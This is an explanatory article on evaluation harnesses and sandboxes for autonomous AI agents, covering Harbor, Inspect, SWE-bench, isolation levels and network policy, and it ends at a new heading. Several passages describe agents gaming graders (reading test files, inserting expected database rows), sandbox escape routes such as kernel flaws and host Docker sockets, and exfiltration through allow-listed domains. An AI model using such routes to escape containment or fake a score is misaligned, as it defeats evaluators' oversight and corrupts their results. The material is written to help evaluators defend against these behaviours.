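# Evaluation Harnesses and Environments for Autonomous AI Agents

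## What an agent evaluation consists of and where it came from

An agent evaluation tests an agent, which is a language model together with the software that lets it take actions toward a goal over many steps. The evaluator gives the agent a goal inside a working computer environment, lets it work there for minutes or hours, and then checks what it did. Before agents, evaluators mostly asked a model a question and marked the answer. That method fails for a system that repairs code, operates websites or does office work, because such a system can report success after doing the job badly, or do the job well and describe it poorly. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) lists approval for deployment, rollback and the granting of autonomy among the decisions that organisations base on evaluation results.

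### One task from reset to score

Suppose an evaluator tests whether an agent can handle routine office work by giving it the instruction "File an expense claim for Tuesday's taxi. The receipt is in your inbox." The agent works in an environment, which is everything it can observe and change during a task. Here the environment consists of a mailbox, an expenses website and the website's database. In other evaluations it may include files, programs or simulated people. The environment runs in a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine that keeps the agent's actions from affecting real accounts. The task consists of the instruction, a starting state, a set of allowed actions, and a grader, which is the program, model or person that turns the result into a score. In this example, the starting state is two taxi receipts in the mailbox (Monday's for €31.00 and Tuesday's for €42.50) and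 three old claims in the database.

The evaluation harness is the software that sets up environments, runs agents in them, enforces limits, calls the grader and stores the logs. It starts the run with a reset, creating a fresh sandbox and loading the starting state into it. It then passes the instruction to the scaffold, the software around the model that supplies its prompt, tools, memory and control loop. The scaffold sends the model the instruction and a list of tools. The model responds with an action, a search of the mailbox for "taxi", and the scaffold runs the search and returns two messages as an observation. The model opens Tuesday's receipt, fills in the claim form and submits it, but the website returns an error, also an observation, because the category field is empty. In its next action, the model selects "travel" and submits the form again.

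The loop stops when the model declares the work finished, the agent exhausts its budget of steps, time, money or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), or part of the software crashes. The grader then queries the database to check that there is exactly one new claim, for €42.50, with Tuesday's date and the right receipt, and that the three old claims are unchanged. This is outcome-based grading, which scores the state the agent leaves behind regardless of the steps it took. The AI company Anthropic illustrates the reason for it with a booking agent whose last message may be "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Trajectory-based grading instead scores the steps, such as whether the agent opened the receipt before it typed in an amount. A grader can also give partial credit, with some for the amount and some for the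 attachment. Each separately scored condition is called a checkpoint.

A trial is one run of one agent on one task from a fresh starting state. Many papers call this a "rollout", and older ones call it an "episode". A trajectory is the ordered record of what the agent observed, wrote and did during the trial.

Even a task this small can produce a misleading score. A bug in the form might block every valid claim, so the evaluator first runs a reference solution, which is known to be correct, to show that the task can be solved and that the grader accepts the solution. An agent with write access to the database could insert the expected row without opening the receipt. This would be an unintended solution, one that earns the score without doing what the evaluator meant to test. The agent could also file the claim properly but empty the mailbox. A grader that checks only the claims table would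 miss this side effect, a change the agent was not asked to make. If the expenses site were a live commercial service, a redesign could break the task for every agent. Such changes in websites, packages or services after a task's release are called drift.

### The formal picture

The notation comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, a simulated online shop, and Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *AgentBench*, a collection of eight test environments, both describe the agent's situation as a partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. "Partially observable" means that the agent sees less than the whole state. With u for the instruction and s₀ for the starting state, a trial runs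 like this:

```
observe      oₜ = O(sₜ)
act          aₜ = agent(u, o₀, a₀, …, oₜ)
transition   sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ)
score        g(sₙ)  or  g(τ),   where τ = (u, o₀, a₀, o₁, …, aₙ₋₁, oₙ)
```

The state sₜ is every file, database row and running process at step t. In the expense task, s₀ included the rule that the category field must not be empty, and the agent learned this only by submitting the form. One observation reveals little of the state, so the agent has to choose its actions using the history as well. The scaffold determines how much of that history the model receives. In AgentBench, Liu and colleagues replaced the oldest messages with a short notice once a conversation passed about 3,500 tokens. Giving the same model a longer memory would change the function in the second line.

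The transition T may be deterministic or random. Yao and colleagues made theirs deterministic, including the search engine, so the same actions always lead to the same pages. Ordinary software has clocks, background processes and network delays, and models usually sample their output at random, so a single trial is one draw from a distribution of possible outcomes.

The last line is the grader. It maps either the final state sₙ or the whole trajectory τ to a number. WebShop has an unusually explicit one. The agent receives a shopping request, buys one product, and earns

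reward = type match × (attributes matched + options matched + 1 if the price is within the limit) ÷ (attributes requested + options requested + 1).

One request is for waterproof black-and-blue sneakers with soft soles for under 90 dollars. It has two attributes (waterproof and soft soles), one option (the colour) and a price limit. An agent that buys waterproof sneakers in the right colours for 80 dollars, but with hard soles, meets three of the four requirements and gets a reward of 3/4. The type match lowers the reward when the product is obviously the wrong kind, because different kinds of product can share attributes and options. Butter and plant-based meat, for example, can both be "cruelty-free" and come in packs of two. The agent can't see the attribute labels, so it has to infer the properties from the product pages.

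### What changes when the test is not a single answer

Unlike a question-and-answer test, an agent test has a state that somebody must build, restore and keep the same for every agent. El Filali and Bedar count the file system, caches, mock services and tool interfaces as part of the input. They also describe a common fault, in which the instruction omits a file path that the grader later assumes. An agent that saves correct work somewhere else then fails, so the score depends on whether the agent guessed the path.

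There is also no single right answer to compare with. The agent in the expense task could read the receipt before or after opening the form, or use the site's keyboard shortcuts. The end state can vary too. Annotators wrote each WebShop instruction with a particular product in mind, but any product that meets the request earns full reward, since a request for a red shirt can match many shirts. A grader that accepted only the original shirt, or the annotator's own sequence of clicks, would fail agents that had completed the task correctly.

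Errors also compound. Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018) observed in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces using Workflow-Guided Exploration* that a single mistake can ruin the whole sequence of actions in web tasks such as booking a flight or answering an email. If a task has twenty steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability 0.95, the agent finishes 36% of the time; at 0.99 per step, it finishes 82% of the time. Agents that notice and undo their mistakes do better than this, but the calculation explains why a modest difference between two models on single steps can become a large one on long tasks.

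An agent with a command line may also be able to read the grading script, edit the test files or write to the database that the grader will query, whereas a model that only answers exam questions cannot access the answer key. Programs found unintended ways to score highly long before they had such tools. OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018) describes a trained program that moved through the walls of a video-game level to get further right and score more. That program exploited a flaw in the game, but an agent with tools may also be able to exploit the rest of the machine on which the task and its grader run.

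### What a score belongs to

The statement "model X scores 60%" is therefore incomplete, because changing the scaffold, environment or budget can also change the score.

AgentBench illustrates fairly cleanly how format checks and turn limits can affect scores, although the models it tested are long obsolete. In its database tasks, 53.3% of trials ended because the model's output broke the required format. Liu and colleagues note that the format check was strict and allowed no retries. The same models would probably have scored higher with a scaffold that returned the error and let them try again. In the lateral thinking puzzles, 82.5% of trials ended at the turn limit or in long repetition. More turns might have helped in some of those trials, but not in those where the model was repeating itself, so the turn limit explains only part of that figure.

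Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) reach the same view from the builder's perspective in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design. They treat performance as a property of the model and the software around it together. They write an agent as ⟨M, H⟩, where M is the model and H is the "execution harness", and divide H into six parts: an observation interface, a context manager, a control loop, an action interface, a store for state and files, and a layer for verification and governance.

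Their H is the scaffold, the software that turns a model into an agent. Many papers from 2026 call this software the "harness", but in its older sense, from testing, the word means the software that runs the test. Anthropic distinguishes the two. Its "evaluation harness" runs the tasks, records the steps and grades the results, while its "agent harness (or scaffold)" lets the model act. Without this distinction, a ten-point gain from an improved "harness" could mean either that the agent got better or that the way it was measured changed.

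### From game emulators to AgentBench

Most parts of this apparatus are older than language-model agents. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) gave researchers one programming interface to hundreds of games for the Atari 2600, a console from 1977. An emulator supplied the screen as the observation, accepted 18 joystick actions and turned changes in the game's points into rewards. It could also reset a game and save and restore its complete state, which was easy because the console had only 128 bytes of memory. The games were appealing because other people had made them for other purposes, so researchers could not shape the test to suit their own methods.

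The experimental design has aged well too. The team tuned its learning programs on five games and tested them on fifty others. It capped each episode at 18,000 frames, or five minutes of play. A limit was necessary because a player in *Tennis* could prolong an episode forever by refusing to serve. The team also ran trivial players for comparison. In *Tennis*, *Double Dunk* and *Journey Escape*, doing nothing beat every learning program because it lost no points. An evaluator who skips that comparison today may learn only after publication that an agent scores worse than one that does nothing. Sharing an environment did not by itself make results comparable, however. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) showed how far the evaluation methods of the environment's users had diverged.

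*OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) generalised the interface. Every Gym environment offers two calls. `reset` samples a starting state and returns the first observation; `step` takes an action and returns the next observation, a reward and a flag that marks the end of the episode. Gym deliberately contained no standard agent, so that anyone could attach a program of any design. That separation now lets an evaluator swap one agent for another without rebuilding the task. Because scores from before and after a change to an environment are not comparable, the developers also promised to give each changed environment a new version number, so that CartPole-v0 would become CartPole-v1. The Farama Foundation later took over maintenance under the name Gymnasium. The successor's paper, *Gymnasium* (2024), describes `step` as "the only mechanism of moving the simulation forward",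 so the game does not advance while the agent is choosing an action.

OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) gave up that convenience to support a wider range of programs. The platform placed any program behind a remote desktop, and the agent looked at pixels and sent keystrokes and mouse movements, as a person would. Each environment came as a Docker image, a packaged file system from which a container starts. The first release had a thousand environments, including Flash games, browser tasks and large commercial games. OpenAI had no uniform way to read a Flash game's score from memory, so it trained a neural network to read the score off the screen. Only 100 of the 1,000 Flash games had reward functions at launch. The games also kept running while the agent computed. Over the public internet, about 150 milliseconds passed between an event on the screen and the effect of the agent's response.

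About sixteen months later, OpenAI replaced Universe with Gym Retro, which returned to console games, and a notice from OpenAI on the code repository marks Universe as deprecated. OpenAI said it made the change because Universe's environments ran asynchronously, could run only in real time, and were often unreliable because they detected the state of a game from the screen. Andrej Karpathy, who worked on the web tasks in Universe, gave a different reason in 2025 to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Karpathy said the project came "way too early" because an agent that clicks and types at random almost never earns a reward, so it has nothing to learn from, and the agents lacked an underlying language model. The two accounts are compatible, since OpenAI was describing problems with the platform and Karpathy was describing problems with the agents.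 The launch announcement supports Karpathy's recollection, since it reports browser tasks that agents could not learn by exploring but could learn from human demonstrations.

Universe's web tasks outlasted the platform. They included Mini World of Bits, a set of 80 small browser exercises that ranged from clicking a given button to replying to a contact in a simulated email program. *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) extended the idea to real websites. Crowdworkers wrote questions and demonstrated how to answer them, and the researchers stored the web traffic so that agents could work on an offline approximation of each site. These recordings were an early way to deal with drift, but they held only the traffic that somebody had captured. The computer-use part of OpenAI's ChatGPT agent had the codename "World of Bits 2", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves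 its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*.

Another line of work dropped the screen. *TextWorld* (2018) generates text adventures, played by reading descriptions and typing commands. Because the software builds each game, it keeps an exact, structured record of the state, which the player sees only through ambiguous prose. An evaluator can check that record directly, without the screen reading that caused problems in Universe. WebShop brought the same advantage to online shopping, a more everyday task, with 1.18 million Amazon products and 12,087 instructions written by crowdworkers. Its results also depend heavily on which measure is reported. The best agent of 2022 averaged 62.4 out of 100 in partial credit but satisfied the full request only 28.7% of the time. Human experts averaged 82.1 and satisfied the full request 59.6% of the time.

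Before AgentBench, researchers had mostly trained a program for the environment in which they tested it. On Atari, for example, a learning program played 5,000 training episodes of a game before its 500 test episodes. AgentBench tested 27 general language models without training them in its environments, giving them only written instructions and usually one worked example. The eight environments covered a Linux command line, a database, a knowledge graph, a card game, puzzles, a text-based household, WebShop and web browsing. A typical command-line task was to make all files in a directory read-only except the user's own. Docker images and separate worker processes kept the environments from interfering with one another. AgentBench classified each trial by how it ended: completion, too long a history, a broken format, an invalid action, or the limit on turns. The strongest model, GPT-4, succeeded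 in 78% of the household tasks and 42.4% of the command-line tasks.

Half of those environments were still games or simplified versions of earlier datasets. From 2023 onward, builders increasingly used real software as the environment, including code repositories in SWE-bench, self-hosted working websites in WebArena, and complete desktop operating systems in OSWorld. General evaluation harnesses such as Inspect and Harbor took over starting sandboxes and collecting logs. A desktop or a repository with all its dependencies has far more hidden state than an Atari console, and a reset has to restore every part of it that can affect the score.

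## Packaging tasks and isolating the agent

An evaluation harness can reset a task only if somebody has written down everything the task needs: the software to install, the files to put in place, the instruction and the program that grades the result. Benchmarks have mostly kept this information in their own formats, so an evaluator who wanted results on five benchmarks had to get five runners working. Harbor and Inspect offer shared formats. The packaged task then has to run in a sandbox, and some sandboxes contain an agent much better than others.

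### A task as a directory of files

Harbor comes from the team that made Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. According to Harbor's *Motivation*, people soon used Terminal-Bench to build evaluations of their own, and the team learned that containerised tasks are hard to define and manage in large numbers. Harbor treats a task as an instruction, an environment and a test script, stored together in a directory. The expense-claim task described earlier might look like this:

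```
file-expense-claim/
  instruction.md
  task.toml
  environment/
    docker-compose.yaml
    mailbox/  expenses-site/  database/
  solution/
    solve.sh
  tests/
    test.sh
```

The settings are in `task.toml`, which could include these lines:

```
[environment]
cpus = 2
memory_mb = 4096
storage_mb = 10240

[agent]
timeout_sec = 900
user = "agent"

[verifier]
timeout_sec = 120
user = "root"
```

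Harbor's term for the grader is "verifier." Here the agent has 15 minutes and runs under an ordinary user account, while the grader has two minutes and runs with administrator rights.

The harness builds the environment from the `environment/` folder. A simple task needs only a Dockerfile, the list of steps from which Docker builds an image. The expense task runs several services at once, so it uses a Compose file, which describes a group of containers and the network between them. The author can also define a health check, a command that Harbor repeats until the environment responds. Without one, the agent might start while the database is still loading and waste part of its 15 minutes on an error page.

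Once the services respond, the harness passes the text of `instruction.md` to the agent. When the agent stops or runs out of time, Harbor copies `tests/` into the environment and runs `test.sh`. In this case the script queries the claims table. A script can check the result in any way, but it must write a number to `/logs/verifier/reward.txt` or, if it measures several things, a set of named numbers to `reward.json`, as Harbor's *Task Structure* describes. Harbor then downloads the log folder so the evaluator still has it after the sandbox is gone.

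Harbor includes a stand-in agent called Oracle, which doesn't call a model. Oracle copies the reference solution from the `solution/` folder into the environment and runs `solve.sh`, and then `test.sh` grades the outcome as usual. Ordinary trials don't use this folder, so a task without a solution will still run, but the evaluator can't check it with Oracle.

Harbor deliberately waits until the agent finishes before copying the tests into the container. Task authors using the older Terminal-Bench format could copy the tests into the image by mistake, where an agent could read them. Harbor's *Differences from Terminal-Bench* lists this among the common errors that the new layout prevents. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026), a collection of coding, web, office and security tasks, uses a similar but stricter layout in which Dockerfiles copy only a `workspace/` folder into the image. An agent could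 still tamper with the container before the tests run there, which Harbor can prevent by running the verifier in a separate environment.

### Inspect, and runners built for one benchmark

Inspect is the framework of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. An Inspect evaluation is a Python program. Its dataset holds samples, each with an input and often a target answer. Its solver produces a result from the input, with either a single model call or a full agent loop, and its scorer grades the result. A sandbox is optional. Meridian Labs' *Modal* documents an add-on that runs Inspect's sandboxes on a commercial cloud service. Its minimal example has one sample ("What is 2+2?", with the target "4"), a solver that sends a system message and calls the model, and the setting `sandbox="modal"`.

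Inspect and Harbor use the word "task" differently, which can mislead people who move between them. An Inspect task is a whole test with many samples, whereas a Harbor task is a single exercise. The frameworks' parts correspond roughly as follows, with FDE-Bench, a benchmark that has its own runner, included for comparison.

| Part of a task | Harbor | Inspect | FDE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | `instruction.md` | the sample's input | `ticket.md` and `spec.yaml` |
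| Starting state | `environment/` | sandbox definition and the sample's files | `workspace/` |
| Grader | `tests/` | scorer | `checks/` |
| Scaffold | any supported agent, chosen for each run | solver | one fixed loop with four tools |
| Limits | `task.toml` | arguments in the Python code | `task.yaml` |

The frameworks also differ in where the agent's software usually runs. An Inspect solver normally runs in the evaluator's process, outside the sandbox, and only certain tools do their work inside it. UK AISI lists `bash()`, `python()` and `text_editor()` among the standard tools that need a sandbox. Harbor also supports this arrangement, which it calls an "external agent", but its *Core Concepts* describes most of its agents as "installed". For these, Harbor puts a product such as Claude Code or Codex CLI into the container and runs it there. An installed agent brings its own tools and works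 much as it does for paying customers. But it needs a connection from the sandbox to the model provider, and usually an API key that is billed for the calls, which makes the sandbox less isolated from the start.

Inspect suits an evaluation whose logic needs code, such as a custom tool or a scorer that calls another model. Harbor suits tasks that many people will run with many agents, because a task directory doesn't depend on Harbor's code. A team can use both, and Meridian Labs' *Task Format* describes Harbor's files for Inspect users.

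A runner for a single benchmark makes sense when the grading needs something unusual. *FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) has 136 tasks in which an agent must turn application code into a running system of web services. Each `task.yaml` lists the files that the runner collects when the agent finishes and the commands that rebuild the system from those files on a clean machine. But anyone with a new agent has to connect it to this runner as well.

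### Adapters and parity checks

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin et al., 2026) reports that 22 agents and more than 80 benchmarks worked with Harbor by May 2026. Connecting every agent to every benchmark separately would take at least 22 × 80 = 1,760 integrations. Connecting each agent and each benchmark once to a shared format would take only about 22 + 80 = 102.

An adapter is a program that connects a benchmark to Harbor. It rewrites each original task as a Harbor directory, rebuilds the environment and wraps the original grading code in a test script. Much of this requires judgement. SpreadsheetBench, a set of 400 problems from Excel forums, recalculated its workbooks with software that runs only on Windows. The adapter uses LibreOffice instead and corrects eleven faults in the evaluation code. SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, includes a tool that tries out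 the application as a user would. The original ran this tool in a separate part of the system, but Harbor had no equivalent, so the adapter runs it in the same part as the agent. Such changes could make a benchmark easier or harder.

Shi and colleagues require two checks of an adapter, which converts an existing benchmark. First, every reference solution must earn full marks, and the adapter's documentation must explain any exceptions. Second, a parity experiment runs the same agent, with the same model, tools, prompt and settings, on the original and converted benchmarks, normally three times each. If the original was a plain question-and-answer test with no agent, the team adds the same command-line agent to both sides. It reports each side's mean score and standard error, s/√k, where k is the number of runs and s is the standard deviation of their scores. The adapter passes this check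 if the two means agree within a margin consistent with their standard errors.

Three runs are too few to reveal a small shift. If the original benchmark gives scores of 60%, 64% and 68%, the standard deviation is 4 points and the standard error is 2.3. If the converted version varies as much, the standard error of the difference between the two means is about 3.3 points, so a real shift of 5 points would be only 1.5 standard errors and could easily go undetected. Some checks are weaker still. The one for CyberGym, a security benchmark, covered only 10 of 1,507 tasks because the images for the full set take up about 10 terabytes. Several others were indirect. The team compared the original with an older Terminal-Bench conversion and that conversion with Harbor, so the uncertainties of both comparisons add up. A gap of a few points between a Harbor score and a published score from the original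 runner is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

A parity result also covers only the configuration that the team ran. The adapter for GAIA2, a benchmark of simulated apps, passed with all 800 reference solutions, and its parity experiment used the benchmark's own default agent. Human reviewers later examined four of its tasks and found that the adapter never triggered the simulated events that the grader was waiting for. Every trial on those tasks timed out, whatever the agent did. The adapter has one mode for the benchmark's own agent and another for command-line agents. The large evaluation that exposed the fault used command-line agents, whereas the parity experiment probably exercised only the other mode. Even a perfect match shows only that the conversion reproduces the original benchmark, including any mistakes in it.

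### What a sandbox shares with its host

Programs access files, networks and hardware through system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Sandboxes differ mainly in which kernel handles those requests.

A container is a group of ordinary processes on the host machine. The host's kernel gives them a restricted view of the files, processes and network, but still handles their system calls directly. One exploitable kernel bug can therefore give an agent control of the host and every other trial running there.

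gVisor, an open-source project from Google, puts a second kernel in between. This kernel is a user-space program, meaning that it runs without the privileges of the real kernel. It receives the container's system calls, handles most of them itself and passes only a limited set of requests to the host. The cost is speed and compatibility. Software builds that open thousands of small files run more slowly, and some programs need features that gVisor lacks.

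A virtual machine runs its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor uses the processor's virtualisation features to separate it from the host. Firecracker, which Amazon developed for its cloud services, runs "microVMs" with almost no emulated hardware. Amazon says each one starts in about 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 megabytes of memory overhead. The host must offer hardware virtualisation, which many rented cloud machines don't. A full virtual machine adds an emulated screen, disks and other devices, so it can run Windows or a complete desktop. It isn't necessarily safer than a microVM, because each emulated device gives an attacker more code to probe.

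| Sandbox | Kernel that answers the agent's programs | Typical start, with the image already on the machine | Extra cost | What an escape requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container | the host's | under a second | very small | a flaw in the host's kernel, or a careless setting |
| Container with gVisor | gVisor's | about a second | small, but higher for programs with many system calls | a flaw in gVisor, and usually another in the host |
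| Firecracker microVM | its own | from a fraction of a second to a few seconds | a few megabytes plus the guest's own memory | a flaw in the hypervisor, the host's kernel or the processor |
| Full virtual machine | its own | tens of seconds to minutes, less from a snapshot | often gigabytes | the same, with more emulated devices to attack |

These start times matter less than they seem to, because downloading an image of several gigabytes can take longer than any of them.

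Evaluation tools offer most of these levels of isolation. UK AISI's *Sandboxes* describes two options built into Inspect: Docker containers and a "local" mode with no isolation. The local mode is only for evaluations that already run entirely inside another sandbox. UK AISI also provides add-ons for Kubernetes, which spreads containers over many machines, and Proxmox, which manages full virtual machines. It intends the Proxmox add-on for high-risk evaluations. Hawk, the evaluation platform of the nonprofit METR, has an option for Kata Containers, which run containers inside lightweight virtual machines. Docker's own agent sandboxes each have a separate kernel.

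The choice of isolation depends on what the agent could reach if it escaped and on what the task asks it to do. A plain container is enough when the trial runs on a disposable machine that holds nothing of value and the task gives the agent no reason to attack the kernel. If the machine also holds credentials, other people's work or other trials, gVisor is a sensible minimum, and a microVM is better when the agent must run Docker itself. Any task that asks the agent to exploit software belongs in a virtual machine on an isolated network. Tasks that need Windows need a full virtual machine, which is usually the simplest choice for a graphical desktop too. When in doubt, the stronger option is the better choice, because model calls often cost more than the isolation. In Shi and colleagues' 2026 evaluation, one run of GPT-5.5 with Codex over 82 tasks used about $178 of tokens, or more than $2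 a task.

### Images, resets, users and secrets

FDE-Bench agents are hard to isolate because they have to build images and start containers, which requires access to a Docker daemon, the background program that creates containers. Giving an agent the control socket of the host's own daemon is easy but unsafe, because anyone who can send commands to that socket can start a container with the host's whole disk attached. An audit by Ding and colleagues found that an early configuration of FDE-Bench exposed the grader's socket to processes on the agent's side. Their published protocol gives each trial its own daemon, running inside a container (an arrangement called Docker-in-Docker), and a second container for the agent's shell. The two containers share an internal network, and the runner destroys both after the trial.

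Evaluators also have to decide how precisely to pin the images. A tag such as `postgres:16` refers to whatever the publisher currently offers under that name, so two builds a month apart can differ. A digest is a hash of the image's contents and always identifies the same image. In FDE-Bench, Ding and colleagues pin base images by version but not by digest, and they acknowledge that changes in the registry can alter a task's difficulty. They rerun the reference solutions before an evaluation to catch such changes, but this detects only changes that break a task, not ones that make it easier.

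Software that the grader downloads can also change over time. Harbor's sample test script runs the testing tool pytest through a command that downloads it if necessary and doesn't specify a version. Installing a fixed version in the grader's image is safer and lets the evaluator turn off the grader's network access.

A new container doesn't guarantee a clean start if anything outside it survives, such as a shared database or package cache. FDE-Bench graded on its server using 12 small Kubernetes clusters, each running at most two trials at once. Every trial had its own namespace, a named partition of the cluster, which the grader deleted afterwards. The grader also rejects submissions that try to create objects outside their namespace. A collision over a network port on the host still invalidated one trial, which the team had to rerun. The server's probes avoid such collisions by using ports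 that the operating system assigns.

The agent should run as an ordinary user unless the task requires more privileges. File permissions can then protect service settings and logs from the agent, while the grader runs with higher privileges, as in the `task.toml` above. FDE-Bench can't restrict the agent this much because its inner Docker daemon runs in privileged mode, which lifts most of a container's restrictions. Ding and colleagues state that their set-up is meant to prevent accidental and opportunistic access and would not stop a hostile model that attacks the kernel. Running each trial in its own microVM would remove much of that weakness, because the privileged daemon would then share a kernel only with its own trial.

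The best way to protect a secret is to keep it out of the sandbox. FDE-Bench, for example, contains no real credentials or external accounts. An installed agent makes this harder because it needs a key for its model, and any program the agent starts can usually read a key stored in an environment variable. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a proxy outside the sandbox that adds the key to outgoing requests, so the agent can use the key but can't read it or send it elsewhere. Docker's sandboxes can also have the host sign data with the user's SSH keys without revealing the keys, but an agent might still use the signatures to log in to a server or publish code in the user's name. Any key that has to go inside the sandbox should be issued for that evaluation alone and have a spending cap.

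### Resource limits

Limits on processors, memory and disk keep one trial from disturbing another, but they also change the task. A correct program can fail because it runs out of memory, and an agent that isn't told the limit can't plan for it. Shi and colleagues added the limits to the instructions for the 82 tasks of Harbor-Index, for example "1 CPU, 2 GB memory, 10 GB storage". Their main cloud provider, Daytona, imposed its own limits of 4 processors, 8 GB of memory and 10 GB of storage, so they left one SWE-bench Verified task out of a comparison with the official leaderboard.

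Load on the host can affect results even when each trial stays within its limits. FDE-Bench checks whether services stay healthy over time, and two of its validation runs failed when the host was short of memory, then passed on an idle machine. Its published results combine trials from a 16-thread laptop with trials from a 192-core server that was also running other work. Ding and colleagues disclose this, but they didn't keep a complete record of which trial ran where, so nobody can check how much the host affected the results. Storing the machine's name and load with each trial would have taken almost no effort.

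### The outbound network

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents under evaluation had reached outside systems. An evaluator can block outbound network access from the sandbox, limit it to a list of permitted destinations, or leave it open.

When the image already contains everything the task needs, the best default is to give the sandbox no network access. This works easily with an external agent, because its calls to the model come from the evaluator's process, outside the sandbox. An agent installed in the sandbox needs access to at least its model provider's address. A firewall around the sandbox does not block web searches that the model provider runs on its own servers, so the evaluator has to switch off such tools in the agent or model settings.

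FDE-Bench uses an allow-list because building images requires downloads. All outbound traffic from the agent passes through a proxy that permits only registries of container images, operating-system packages and programming-language packages. The proxy logs every request. An audit of past runs found that agents had reached PyPI, the registry of Python packages, and that the proxy had blocked GitHub.

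An allow-list controls where traffic goes, but not what it contains. Docker warns that permitting a broad domain such as github.com permits everything on it, including material from other users, and that an agent could use such a site to send data out. Docker also mentions domain fronting, a technique that disguises traffic to a forbidden site as traffic to a permitted one. Package registries have a similar weakness, since almost anybody can publish to them. If the task is to fix a bug in a public library, the registry may offer a later version that already contains the fix.

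The grader needs its own network policy. In FDE-Bench, the grader's builds had unrestricted internet access. Those builds run Dockerfiles that the agent wrote, so a submission could contact sites that the proxy had blocked for the agent. For instance, it could download part of its solution from GitHub during the build. Ding and colleagues report no case of this, but the problem is easy to overlook because the agent has already stopped by then.

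Many tasks need network access at one stage but not at another. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, set-up scripts for its coding agent, Codex, have full internet access in the cloud, but the agent, which runs afterwards, has none by default. Harbor's *Network Policy* lets evaluators set `public`, `no-network` or `allowlist` separately for the environment, the agent's run and the verifier. Claude Code, for example, can install itself from the internet and then reach only Anthropic's servers. An older version of Harbor's task format had only a yes-or-no field, `allow_internet`.

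If a sandbox provider can't enforce the requested mode, Harbor refuses to start the trial rather than run it under a weaker policy that nobody notices. Hawk, METR's platform, rejects any task whose own files request internet access when the evaluator has allowed none for that set of evaluations. Without that rule, a task's author could open the network for an evaluator who had never read the file.

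Open internet access is appropriate mainly when the task is about the live web. The evaluator then has to accept that the task may drift as websites change, and should assume that the agent can find any published answer and affect real services.

### Local or cloud execution

An agent spends much of a trial waiting for the model to respond, so processors limit the number of simultaneous trials less than expected. For this reason, Harbor's documentation recommends cloud sandboxes, and it gives an example with 32 simultaneous trials on a cloud provider. A local machine is easier to inspect, and the environment's data stays on it. Shi and colleagues ran most tasks in the cloud on Daytona, moved those that exceeded its limits to local Docker, and used Modal for tasks that needed graphics processors.

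A task that runs on one cloud provider may not run on another. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Sandboxes* supports environments with several services on Daytona but not on Modal, so the expense task could not run on Modal. The same Compose file can also give an agent different network access depending on where it runs. Plain Docker normally connects a container to the internet unless the file forbids it, while Hawk on Kubernetes blocks access unless something in the set-up grants it. METR warns that its guarantees don't carry over to other providers and tells users to verify the isolation before they rely on it.

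Evaluators can verify isolation directly by trying to break it from inside the agent's environment. FDE-Bench runs live probes of its isolation against every release. A useful set of probes would run from the agent's own account and try to open a forbidden website, connect to the host's Docker socket, read the grader's files, reach another trial's containers and request credentials from the cloud provider's internal address. Evaluators should repeat the probes after every change of provider, image or harness version, because any of these changes can alter a default setting without causing an error.

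## Turning code repositories into tasks

A code repository with a long public history contains most of the parts of a task. Users report problems in issues, which are numbered tickets on a site such as GitHub. A developer responds with a proposed set of changes, called a pull request, which often includes tests that show the problem is gone. The issue can serve as the instruction, the old code as the starting state, the developer's change as the reference solution, and the tests as the grader. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a procedure that many later coding benchmarks follow.

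### The SWE-bench procedure

1. Collect pull requests. Jimenez and colleagues took 93,139 from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that the maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue (a phrase such as "fixes #24" gives the link) and that changed at least one test file. This left 11,407 candidates.
2. Split each change in two. Edits to files with a word such as "test" in their path become the test patch, and the other edits become the reference solution, or "gold patch".
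3. Check out the commit, or saved version of the code, on which the developer based the pull request. The agent will start from this version.
4. Install the project and everything it depends on.
5. Add the new tests and run them on the old code, then apply the reference solution and run them again.
6. Compare the two runs. Keep the candidate only if at least one test changed from fail to pass. Record those tests, along with the tests that passed both times.

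These steps left 2,294 tasks, a fifth of the candidates. Each task's instruction consists of the issue's title and description, plus any comments posted before the pull request's first commit, since later comments might discuss the fix. Builders also have to keep the agent from finding the fix in the repository's later history.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a Python library converts text such as "2h" into seconds. Issue 412 reads: "`parse_duration('5x')` returns 5. Unknown units should be rejected." Pull request 415 "fixes #412" by changing a few lines in `parser.py` and adding a test to `test_parser.py`. The two test runs give these results:

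| Test | Old code | With the reference solution | Use in grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| `test_unknown_unit` | fail | pass | must now pass |
| `test_hours` | pass | pass | must still pass |
| `test_no_unit` | pass | pass | must still pass |
| `test_locale` | fail | fail | ignored |

The agent receives the issue and the old code, but not the new test. In one trial, its fix rejects any unit not on a list. This also rejects a plain "5", which the library has always read as five seconds. The evaluation harness applies the agent's edits to a fresh copy of the code and runs the tests. `test_unknown_unit` passes but `test_no_unit` fails, so the agent scores 0 even though it fixed the reported problem. In another trial, its fix still accepts inputs with no unit, all three tests pass, and it scores 1. A task counts as resolved only if all its tests pass, and the benchmark score is the percentage of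 tasks the agent resolves. The median SWE-bench task has one test that must go from failing to passing and 51 that must keep passing.

### Why old code is hard to build

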